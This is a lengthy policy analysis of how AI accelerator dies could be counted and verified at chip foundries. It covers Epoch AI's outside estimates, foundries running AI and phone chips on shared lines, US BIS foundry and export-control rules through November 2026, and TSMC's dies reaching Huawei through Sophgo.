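Epoch accounts for the later part of the delay by assigning about 77 percent of the wafers behind one quarter's sales to the previous quarter. This is good enough for market research, but an inspector at the foundry can get a more accurate count by following each lot, regardless of calendar quarter, until all its dies have been shipped, scrapped or stored.

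Engineering wafers are a smaller problem. Before mass production, the designer needs trial wafers to find faults in the chip. Engineers also make some wafers with deliberately fast or slow transistors to see how much variation the design can tolerate. Nobody intends to sell these dies, but many of them work. The 100 engineering wafers in the table hold as many dies as the 1 percent gap, so engineering wafers should stay in the balance as products until someone destroys them.

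Companies also store finished wafers in "die banks", sometimes for months, while they wait for packaging capacity or customers. If nobody has tested the wafers, the auditor knows only how many gross dies they hold. At the 72 percent yield of the tested wafers, the 44,450 untested dies in the table should include about 32,000 good ones, but a yield five percentage points higher or lower would change that figure by more than 2,000. An inspector could have the wafers tested early or, more cheaply, count them, record their laser marks and seal the boxes.

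An estimate based on Nvidia's revenue misses dies that have left the foundry until the chips are sold, and stocks of unsold chips can be large. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s, an H100 with more memory, in stock at the end of 2025. In April 2025, US export restrictions had stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s.

### What Epoch AI can estimate from outside

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of accelerator numbers, without access to any foundry's records. Its method varies with what each designer discloses, according to the *Methodology* for its sales data.

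For Nvidia, Epoch starts with the company's reported revenue from computing hardware. It splits this among chip models, using what executives tell investors about each generation, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. The resulting chip count depends heavily on that price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, excluding versions for China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

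Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that Epoch could check its model against. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China through October 2025, and Epoch's model gave 4.3 million. For Blackwell, the next generation, his figure was 6 million dies, or 3 million packages of two dies each. The model gave 2.54 million packages, about 15 percent too low. Mistaking Huang's die count for a package count would have doubled the total, a much larger error than the model's.

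Google doesn't sell most of its accelerators, known as TPUs, so Epoch estimates their number from its supplier's revenue. The supplier, an American chip company called Broadcom, does part of the design work and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch estimates that Google accounted for around $12 billion of Broadcom's revenue in 2025. To estimate the price of each TPU, it adds up the costs of the wafer, memory and packaging, then adds Broadcom's likely profit. The TPU v7, the newest model in the estimate, costs perhaps $5,000 to make, and Epoch puts its price at about $12,000. The cost of the die depends on yield, so Epoch's guess about yield at TSMC also affects the total.

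The method went wrong most clearly for Amazon. In January 2026, Epoch estimated from data center evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and wrote in a dataset note that it was "relatively confident" that shipments exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch switched to Amazon's figure and published the size of its error. For Huawei, whose accelerator dies now come from SMIC, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which disagree widely.

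Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent intervals for its estimates where possible, and most extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For the third quarter of 2024, the estimate for H100s and H200s was 791,000, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. Even this interval spans more than 250,000 chips. The database is meant to count chips delivered and ready to install, which excludes dies in storage and unsold accelerators.

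Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts the number of accelerators shipped by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. About half were Nvidia's, and they provided over 66 percent of the computing power. Production has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100s. It also reports that the computing power sold each quarter by all designers combined has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

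Epoch also estimates TSMC's total wafer output by dividing the company's revenue from each node by a typical price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 per wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated 385,000, and Epoch's figures for the four quarters of 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. These outside estimates agree closely, but the four largest American accelerator designers used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity that year, which is about as much as the estimates differ. Subtracting all other production from an estimate of TSMC's output therefore can't give a reliable count of AI wafers.

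Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15.7 million chips traced to an owner, out of 20.2 million, also comes from Epoch's total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes dividing estimated sales among companies, based mostly on analysts' figures and the largest cloud companies' spending, so "traced" overstates what Epoch did. Epoch doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips in these ownership figures, although it separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

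## Why do AI dies share production lines with phone and CPU chips?

Outsiders struggle to separate a foundry's AI wafers from the rest of its output because all the wafers go through the same machines. A leading-edge fab may process accelerators, phone processors and CPUs (the general-purpose processors in laptops and servers) on the same day. Foundries share machines between these chips for both technical and financial reasons.

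### One process, many designs

A process node is a fixed sequence of steps and the machines that carry them out. The fab builds the transistors first, then adds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring on top. For each layer, one machine deposits a film, a lithography machine prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating, and an etcher removes whatever the coating leaves exposed. Other machines clean and polish the surface before the next layer.

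Getting this sequence to work takes a long time. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. A foundry won't redo that work for one customer. It gives every designer the same rules on how narrow wires can be and how close together they can run, and the designers draw chips that follow those rules.

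Mostly, only the mask set changes from one product to the next. When a batch of phone wafers reaches a lithography machine, the machine loads the phone chip's mask for that layer. If the next batch holds accelerators, the machine swaps in their mask. Some settings, such as exposure strength and polishing time, also change because they depend on how densely the pattern covers the wafer. The fab's software looks these up for each batch.

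Designers can also choose options such as the number of wiring layers and whether the transistors favor speed or low power use. These choices often differ between an accelerator and a phone processor. But server CPUs also need speed and a lot of power, so their designers tend to pick the same options as accelerator designers. An unusual setting is therefore weak evidence that a lot contains AI dies.

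Moving a product to another foundry is much harder, because the design rules and process steps are different. Tesla is having both TSMC and Samsung make its next AI chip, and each foundry needs its own tape-out. Unnamed sources cited in *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향* (김, 2026) said the TSMC tape-out came a quarter before Samsung's.

### Why foundries mix products

Leading-edge machines are so expensive that a foundry can't afford to leave them idle. TSMC plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026, 70 to 80 percent of it in advanced process technologies. Suppose a fab writes off $20 billion of machines over five years, or $4 billion a year. If it runs at its full capacity of 360,000 wafers a year, the machines cost about $11,100 per wafer. If orders fill only two-thirds of that capacity, they cost about $16,700 per wafer. TSMC's gross margin rose by 1.5 percentage points in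 the second quarter of 2026, and the company cited busier fabs as one reason.

Mixing products helps keep the machines busy because customers' needs peak at different times. Phone makers want most of their chips in the months before a launch, while accelerator orders follow new chip generations and data center construction. Sometimes the peaks coincide. *TSMC 3Q25 earnings hit a record high with gross margin near 60%* (Chen and Chen, 2025) reports that TSMC ran its 5 nm and 3 nm lines at full capacity in the third quarter of 2025 to meet AI demand and supply a wave of new phones. With AI demand this strong, TSMC could probably fill a fab with accelerators alone, but some machines would then sit idle whenever a big customer's new design was late.

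Phone chips are also often the first products on a new node, partly because they are small. A new process has many defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, an invented but plausible figure for an immature process, the simple yield model from the previous section gives a defect-free share of 61 percent for 100-square-millimeter phone dies and under 2 percent for H100 dies. Phone makers also order in huge volumes on a yearly schedule, which gives the foundry's engineers many wafers to learn from.

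Accelerators then move onto production lines that have already been refined by making phone chips. Apple put a 5 nm processor into its phones in 2020, and Nvidia's H100 followed in 2022 on a variant of the same node. In late 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators were still on the 5 nm family, while Apple and MediaTek, a designer of phone processors, were using 3 nm (heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*). By August 2026, 김 was reporting that orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had led TSMC to speed up its 3 nm expansion. Apple's next phone processor was expected to be one of the main products on 2 nm, according to *TSMC разширява агресивно производството на най-модерните си чипове* (2026), from the Bulgarian business site Money.bg.

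AI, phone and CPU chips share individual fabs as well as nodes. Apple announced in February 2025 that mass production of its chips had begun at TSMC's first Arizona fab, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. Wei wants the whole Arizona site to serve customers "in smartphone, AI and HPC [high-performance computing] applications", according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*.

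The overlap could shrink on some future nodes. TSMC's A16 process supplies power to the transistors from the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. Wei expects some AI accelerators to use backside power but considers it unnecessary for phones, according to Taiwanese reporter 周 (2026) in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. A line without phone chips would be easier to monitor, although it could still make server CPUs.

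### How much of the leading edge is AI?

TSMC breaks down its quarterly revenue by node and by type of product, but not by both together. The node figures below are percentages of wafer revenue, and the product figures are percentages of total revenue.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | 3 | 8 |
| 3 nm | 23 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 nm | 37 | 33 | 28 |
| 7 nm | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| High-performance computing | 57 | 66 | 68 |
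| Smartphones | 30 | 22 | 21 |

The latest node figures come from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026), and the product figures for a year earlier come from the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*.

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell because the rest of its revenue grew, while phone revenue barely changed. TSMC (2025) reported total revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and a year later it was $46.7 billion. Applying the shares in the smartphone row gives phone revenue of about $9.9 billion and $9.8 billion for those quarters. The fabs still process a great many phone wafers.

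The 68 percent for high-performance computing also doesn't mean that two-thirds of the wafers are for AI. The category includes CPUs, and Wei told investors in July that AI agents were reviving demand for data center CPUs. Total revenue also includes packaging and testing, on which accelerator designers spend heavily.

Even a node's share of wafer revenue can be far from its share of wafers, because wafers on newer nodes cost much more. TSMC earned 41 percent of its wafer revenue from 2 nm and 3 nm in the third quarter of 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) notes that these nodes made up a relatively small part of the 4.476 million wafers shipped that quarter. Press reports from Money.bg and 김 put monthly output during 2026 at 150,000 to 180,000 wafers for 3 nm and 50,000 to 80,000 for 2 nm. At those rates, the two nodes made up roughly 13 to 17 percent of the wafers shipped.

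The best available estimate of AI's share is still Epoch AI's figure for the four largest American designers, about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2025. The share has probably risen since. If the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power had come only from extra wafers rather than better chips, and TSMC had added no capacity, the share in 2026 would be about 25 percent. Chips did improve and TSMC did expand, so the true figure is probably between 10 and 25 percent. This range leaves out smaller designers, and people outside TSMC can't estimate the share much more precisely.

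AI's share of the dies is even smaller than its share of the wafers. By the formula in the previous section, a wafer holds about 640 phone dies of 100 square millimeters, or about 63 H100 dies. If 20 percent of a fab's wafers were H100s and the rest were phone processors, only about 2.4 percent of its gross dies would be for AI.

### Capacity gives a ceiling

An inspector can use the number of wafers a fab can process to work out the most AI dies it could make, but this ceiling is too high to be of much use. If TSMC devoted 180,000 3 nm wafers a month to dies the size of the H100's, it would make over 11 million dies a month, before yield losses. By the end of 2025, all designers combined had shipped a total of roughly 20 million accelerators.

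Electricity and chemical purchases have the same limitation. They would hardly change if a fab made accelerators instead of phone chips, because two wafers on the same node need similar amounts of gas, coating and power whatever chips they carry. Purchases could still help an inspector check the total number of wafers. If a fab declared 30,000 wafers a month but bought enough chemicals for 40,000, the inspector would have reason to question the difference.

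Suppose this fab secretly replaces 300 of its 30,000 monthly phone wafers with H100 wafers. It gains about 19,000 gross accelerator dies and loses 192,000 phone dies. Phone chip output falls by 1 percent, which slightly lower yield that month could also explain.

A fab doesn't need new machines to switch from phone or CPU chips to AI dies, but it does need a finished design, a mask set and about three months to process the wafers. Someone also has to supply HBM and package the dies. A foundry that already makes accelerators has the masks in storage, so it could resume production soon after an agreed halt. A fab that had to stop making AI chips under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could comply and stay fully busy with phone chips. Satellite images or power readings could not distinguish it from a fab that was still making AI chips.

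Switching between nodes takes more work, but foundries do it. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers, and it also lets its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines support one another when one is short of capacity. The maximum output of any one node can therefore change without a new building. In July 2026, TSMC was also adding three 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. As accelerators move to 3 nm, inspectors will have more plants to visit than the two or three 5 nm ones that Scher and colleagues had in mind.

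### Inspecting chips that aren't for AI

To confirm that a fab made only the AI dies it declared, an inspector has to check that its other wafers contain no AI dies. In the example above, the fab processes 1,200 lots a month, and 12 of them contain hidden accelerators. If the inspector examines 60 lots at random and always recognizes an accelerator, the chance of finding at least one of the 12 is about 46 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires examining about 260 lots, more than a fifth of the month's production, and almost all of them will belong to companies that have done nothing wrong.

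An inspector who checks mask sets instead of lots still needs to see the mask sets for phone chips and CPUs. The companies that design those chips will object, because a foundry's customers compete with one another and trust it to keep their designs secret.

An inspector could clear many products by die size, without studying the circuits, because the difference in size between a phone die and an H100 is visible on the wafer. This doesn't work for every product, because some network switches and gaming processors also use very large dies, and an accelerator can be assembled from small ones.

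The draft treaty would allow some of this intrusion. Its monitoring covers any plant "potentially producing" AI chips, which today would include every leading-edge fab. Members would also need authorization before selling advanced non-AI chips to countries outside the agreement, so some phone and CPU sales would have to be tracked too. Scher and colleagues still expect "relatively small spillover effects" on other chips, because they think AI chips are easy to distinguish from them.

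### Are AI chips easy to tell apart?

MIRI's researchers give two answers to this question, and each makes sense for a different kind of inspector.

The pessimistic answer, that it is hard to tell a chip's function from its outward characteristics, comes from a comparison with missiles and assumes an inspector who has to stay outside the fab and can't see the designs. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could wait outside certain former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. That method would fail at a fab because a carrier with 25 phone wafers looks and weighs the same as one with 25 accelerator wafers.

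The optimistic answer, that AI chips are "easily differentiated" from phone chips, comes from the discussion of spillover effects. It also appears almost word for word on the website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a version of the treaty. This answer relies on HBM and matrix-multiplying circuits to tell the chips apart, so it assumes that the inspector can examine the finished package or read its specifications, and that designers aren't trying to disguise their products. MIRI's researchers describe these features only "as a snapshot" and expect designs to change.

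Modern phone processors have matrix circuits too, though small ones, for tasks such as improving photographs. TSMC's 3 nm node is used for both Qualcomm's latest Snapdragon phone processor and Tesla's AI5, which is due to go first into humanoid robots, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026). Tesla calls the AI5 an AI chip, but a robot's processor isn't a data center accelerator. An inspector who looked only for matrix circuits could flag both products.

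An inspector inside a foundry can learn more about a chip than one at the gate, but less than someone holding a finished accelerator. With access to the mask layout, an engineer could probably classify most products quickly from the die's size, its HBM connections and the share of its area used for matrix multiplication. Inspectors can therefore identify AI dies at the foundry only if phone and CPU companies let them see part of their designs, which would affect those companies more than MIRI's researchers suggest.

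## How do foundries check who their customers are and what they are making?

Foundries already investigate their customers, because US export law can penalize them for making a powerful chip for the wrong company. In a know-your-customer check, a foundry finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what its order is for. These checks are meant to keep accelerators away from China and several other countries, so any rough count of dies they produce is a by-product.

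The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls on chips. They apply to TSMC and Samsung as well as Intel because leading-edge fabs depend on American machines, software and technology, and the United States claims control over what those fabs make with them.

### From first contact to shipment

Suppose Alder, the invented designer from the earlier examples, is a new company in Singapore and asks TSMC to make its two-die accelerator. TSMC can verify some facts itself but has to rely on Alder or its suppliers for others.

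| Subject | What TSMC can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Alder's registration, and whether US lists of restricted companies include it | That Alder is a real chip business |
| Ownership and location | Registered address and shareholders | Who stands behind the shareholders |
| Performance | Very little before the chip runs | The speed that Alder declares |
| Node | The node | Nothing |
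| Transistors per die | An approximate number | Nothing |
| Contents of the package, including HBM | Everything, if TSMC does the packaging | Otherwise, the packager's or Alder's account |
| Packager | The address to which it ships the wafers | What happens to the dies there |
| Destination | The first delivery | The final user |

For the first row, TSMC can use the vetting form that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published with its main rule for foundries. The form's questions cover the designer's legitimacy, the other parties to the deal, and matches with the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted companies and people. They also cover general signs of trouble, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a party that seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" to any question is a "red flag" that the foundry must investigate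 before it goes ahead.

Screening customers against a list identifies only the names already on it, so a new front company would pass. BIS reports persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Overpayment is also a weak warning sign while every accelerator designer is competing for scarce capacity.

Ownership is harder to check than identity. The US rules depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. TSMC's guidance covers customers' locations, parents, shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). But if Alder's Singaporean shareholder secretly holds the shares for someone in Shenzhen, the foundry would reach the wrong conclusion about Alder's ownership even if every document Alder supplied were genuine. If the order comes through an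 intermediary, as Google's TPU orders do, the foundry also has to trace the intermediary's ownership.

Alder also has to declare how fast its chip will be. The US rules measure this by total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Alder's package performs 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 40,000. An H100 scores about 15,800. The export category for the most powerful AI chips, 3A090.a, starts at a score of 4,800. The threshold is lower for chips with a high performance density, which is the score divided by the die area that the rules count.

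If Alder declared a score of 4,000, TSMC would have no finished chip to check it against. Alder also sets the final speed only after the wafers have left the fab. TSMC knows the node and the die size without Alder's help, because it runs the process and prints the die itself.

The package is harder for TSMC to check. HBM and the second die are added during packaging, so if Alder uses an outside packager, TSMC has to ask what the finished product contains. The final user is even harder to check. TSMC's annual report emphasizes that the company has limited knowledge of final users, and its ordinary records support this. TSMC also has an interest in emphasizing it, since a supplier is harder to blame for a customer it couldn't see.

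### The warning sign of October 2023

BIS first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later, it gave foundries a warning sign, Red Flag 19, to help them recognize such chips even when customers describe them falsely. If a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry must treat it as very likely to need a license, whatever performance the customer has declared. The foundry must then ask about the use, the user and the country. If the answers don't settle the matter, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

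Red Flag 19 would catch an honest order for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors by Nvidia's count. A customer trying to evade it could keep a design under the 50 billion threshold. BIS later concluded that chips below that threshold could reach the performance level in 3A090.a, and that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on them. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. By the end of 2024, TSMC dies had been found in Huawei accelerators, and BIS was preparing a stricter rule.

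### The presumption of January 2025

The new rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must presume that any logic die made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted accelerator under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centers. This presumption covers processors for phones, laptops and cars, but not memory chips, and it applies until the foundry has an accepted reason to set it aside.

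BIS said it relies on the node and the number of transistors instead of the design file because customers can misstate a chip's performance in ways that are hard for a foundry to detect. It added that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze confidential design files, and that even a foundry allowed to do so may have difficulty working out performance from them. But the foundry knows the node immediately and can establish the number of transistors by talking to the packager.

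These are good reasons not to use design files to enforce an export rule that depends on a precise performance score. They are weaker reasons not to use the files for a count, because inspectors would only need to recognize accelerators, not calculate their scores. Governments could also require foundries to change the contracts.

The rule's method of counting transistors avoids the design file altogether:

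approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process node can fit into a square millimeter. Designers never fill a whole die that tightly, so the result is usually too high. At 140 million transistors per square millimeter, a rough figure for 5 nm, the H100's 814 square millimeters would hold 114 billion transistors, well above Nvidia's count. The customer can't lower the result by lying, though, because the foundry knows both the die's area and the density.

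BIS set its main threshold at 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For packages without HBM, the threshold is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. At 5 nm, a die of about 214 square millimeters holds 30 billion transistors. At that density, each of Alder's 800-square-millimeter dies holds 112 billion and the pair holds 224 billion, while a 100-square-millimeter phone processor holds 14 billion. A single 16 nm die can't reach the threshold even if it fills the whole exposure field, because the process fits only about 30 million transistors into a square millimeter.

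A laptop processor can reach 30 billion transistors, though. A 3 nm process fits about 200 million transistors per square millimeter, so 30 billion take up 150 square millimeters. The threshold therefore separates small chips from large ones, and some large chips have nothing to do with AI.

A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the die's designer or the designer meets the criteria for "authorized" status, if the foundry packages the die itself, or if it sends the die to an approved packager.

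The January 2025 list has 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. US agencies considered factors including each company's record of complying with export controls, its history of buying advanced chips, and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. A company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't qualify, because BIS thinks it could come under pressure to give foundries false information. For companies on the list, the foundry may rely on the designer's own statement of a chip's performance and doesn't have to check the chip itself.

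Authorized designers don't need individual approval from BIS. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in the export rules' groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies. They must not be located in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or have a parent company there. They must also agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. After a cutoff date, a designer can have this status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

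In the two packaging routes, the company that packages the chip can attest that the finished product is under the transistor limit. That company can be the foundry, if it does the packaging outside the embargoed countries, or an approved packager. The 2025 list has 24 approved packagers, including ASE, Amkor and the packaging operations of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Their statements are more reliable than the customer's because the packager handles every die in the package, but it still has to learn each die's process node from the company that made the die.

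Most orders would pass by one of these routes. BIS expected its changes to produce only 375 more license applications a year, and it noted that the countries eligible for authorized status account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. But Alder would have to win approval or get a license, because it can't be authorized as a Singaporean company and its package, with 224 billion transistors, is far over the transistor limit.

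### Do the quarterly reports amount to a count?

The January 2025 rule requires foundries to file quarterly reports with BIS, which sounds like the start of an official count. A report covers the foundry's authorized designers. It contains:

- each designer's name, address and point of contact
- the completed vetting form
- a description of each category of chip sold that quarter that belongs in 3A090.a or that the foundry must presume belongs there, with the designer, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity

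The quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due about a month later. The first covered the three months from January 31, 2025, and was due on May 31.

These reports would be a poor basis for counting accelerators, mainly because they leave out the approved designers. Those include Nvidia, which accounts for about half of all accelerators shipped by the end of 2025, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. The accelerators in the reports come from smaller or newer companies, which fits BIS's stated aim of gaining visibility into companies it hadn't yet approved.

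The quantities are also hard to use. The reports include chips that are only presumed to belong in 3A090.a, so some entries may be for phone or car chips. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to the "quantity sold" without specifying wafers, dies or packages. For Alder's lot K3F07, that could mean 23 wafers, 966 good dies or up to 483 packages. Whichever unit is used, a sales figure alone isn't enough to account for all the dies made.

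BIS could give the US government a fairly complete list of accelerator dies sold by TSMC, Samsung and Intel if it extended the quarterly reports to all approved designers and specified dies as the unit. The Chinese government would still have to trust the US government's total. BIS made foundries responsible for reporting because there are few of them, which is much the same reason Scher and colleagues would start at the factory. BIS also noted that it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers that raise security concerns.

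### Eighteen months of doubt

BIS issued the foundry rule in the same week as the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful AI chips. The foundry rule relied on that requirement. Under the presumption, a foundry had to classify a die as 3A090.a, so it generally needed a license even to ship the die to a packager in Taiwan.

In May 2025, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it, but it left the text in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a "lack of clarity" from then on about which parts of the rule were still valid. Foundries apparently still had to presume that an unknown designer's 7 nm die was a data center chip, but it was no longer obvious that they needed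 a license to send it anywhere except China and other restricted countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently regarded the foundry rule as still in force. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff for authorized designers from April 13 to December 31, 2026. BIS expected the extra time to bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions and add 20 approved designers. The extension did not settle whether a license was necessary. It also prolonged the quarterly reports, because foundries stop reporting on a designer once BIS approves it. Designers that apply at the end of 2026 can stay authorized until late June 2027, after which foundries may have few companies left to report on.

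### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the new rule concerns data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Chips now require a license if they are bound for a data center that provides such companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s.

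The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes in detail the two main changes for foundries. One is that designers can no longer use the packaging routes if they are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, a country already subject to chip restrictions, such as China, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers those last five to have an unusually high risk of diversion.

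| Designer and its ultimate parent | Approved status | Authorized status | Packaging routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country | Possible | Possible, for a limited time | Still open |
| Both in one of the five newly restricted countries | Possible | Not possible | Closed |
| Either in China | Not possible | Not possible | Closed |

Suppose Birch, another invented company in Singapore, designs the 100-square-millimeter phone processor with 14 billion transistors. Until November 18, ASE could package the chip and clear it without a license by attesting that it was below the threshold. Birch now needs either BIS's approval or a license for the same chip.

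The other change closes the gap left by the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry or packager needs a license to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption in Israel, a close US ally with many chip designers, because companies with headquarters there can't be authorized. Unless BIS has already approved them, they need licenses for their advanced chips.

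BIS also broadly interprets an older control on chips "for an entity" based in China or owned from there. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that this phrase has always covered a Chinese company that buys through someone else, and it advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. On that reading, a foundry that ships Alder's chips to Singapore could need a license if a Chinese company was the real buyer, whatever the shipping papers show. This makes it more important to find out who the real buyer is, which is the most difficult part of the customer check.

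Korean industry saw the change mainly as the loss of a shortcut. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the approved-packager route as a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries. It reported that the US aimed to stop Chinese companies from using paper companies abroad to obtain advanced chips, and that there was concern for Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers. Several of those packagers, including Nepes and SFA Semicon, are on BIS's approved list. They can still package the chips, but their confirmation no longer clears orders from the affected designers.

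The rule also introduces monthly reports that are closer to what an inspector would want. They cover chips sent to the five newly restricted countries for companies with a US headquarters or parent. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. An inspector could use them to add up computing power as well as chips. But they cover only those shipments, and they record exports instead of a fab's output.

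### The holds at TSMC and Samsung

TSMC reacted almost immediately by halting affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customers get US licenses, according to sources cited by The Straits Times. That leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and without HBM or advanced packaging. Publicly, TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply where they applied.

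Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would stop some shipments, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). The report named Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as Samsung customers. Not all of their chips were on hold, and nobody had confirmed how many were.

The holds may have extended beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also stopped shipments to designers elsewhere while it reviewed their compliance. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the delays would hurt startups in many Asian countries. This is plausible, since the rule covers Singaporean and Malaysian designers. However, The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and that Tom's Hardware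 gave neither the number of shipments nor the length of the delay.

The presumption had applied to all chips at 16 nm and below since January 2025, so Tom's Hardware also overstates the change when it presents the rule as extending controls from AI chips to all chips at those nodes. But until November, a Chinese phone chip designer could overcome the presumption with a packager's statement, and few people outside the industry had reason to notice it.

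The foundries could act this quickly because they already had each order's node, its designer's address and the designer's declared parent on file. They didn't have to work out which chips were accelerators, and they stopped phone processors as well. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), also relaying the Financial Times, reports that BIS is expected to grant licenses for consumer processors, though the wait could delay production considerably. For these customers, BIS, rather than the packager, will now have to tell phone chips from AI chips, one license application at a time.

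## How did TSMC come to make AI dies for Huawei?

BIS wrote its January 2025 foundry rule after TSMC had made millions of dies that apparently went into Huawei's AI accelerators. TSMC's customer of record was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and no public evidence shows that TSMC knew Huawei was involved. TSMC probably counted the dies accurately but recorded them under the wrong company.

### From the orders to the teardown

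TSMC used to make chips openly for Huawei, including for its Ascend accelerators. The United States tightened its export controls on Huawei in May and August 2020, and TSMC says its shipments to the company ended on September 15 of that year. Further controls in October 2022 required TSMC to get a US license to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

Sophgo placed its orders in 2023 and 2024, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). He wrote that Sophgo bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers "as if they were their own products" and then diverted them to Huawei. The wafers were made on TSMC's 7 nm node.

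Sophgo was an operating business. Its website listed research centers in over ten cities, according to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). It was affiliated with Bitmain, a Chinese company that sells cryptocurrency mining machines, and the two shared a founder.

The research firm TechInsights exposed the arrangement when it took apart an Ascend 910B, an accelerator Huawei released in 2022, and identified one of the several dies in the package as TSMC's. After learning of this in the first half of October 2024, TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese authorities, stopped shipments to the customer and began an investigation.

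The story became public over about ten days. On October 18, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’* (Lim, 2024) covered TSMC's response to reports that the US was investigating whether the company had made chips for Huawei. Reuters reported the teardown on October 22 and the halted shipments on October 23. By October 27, Reuters' sources had named Sophgo and said that its orders matched the die in the 910B.

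Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. Reuters couldn't establish how the die had reached Huawei's product.

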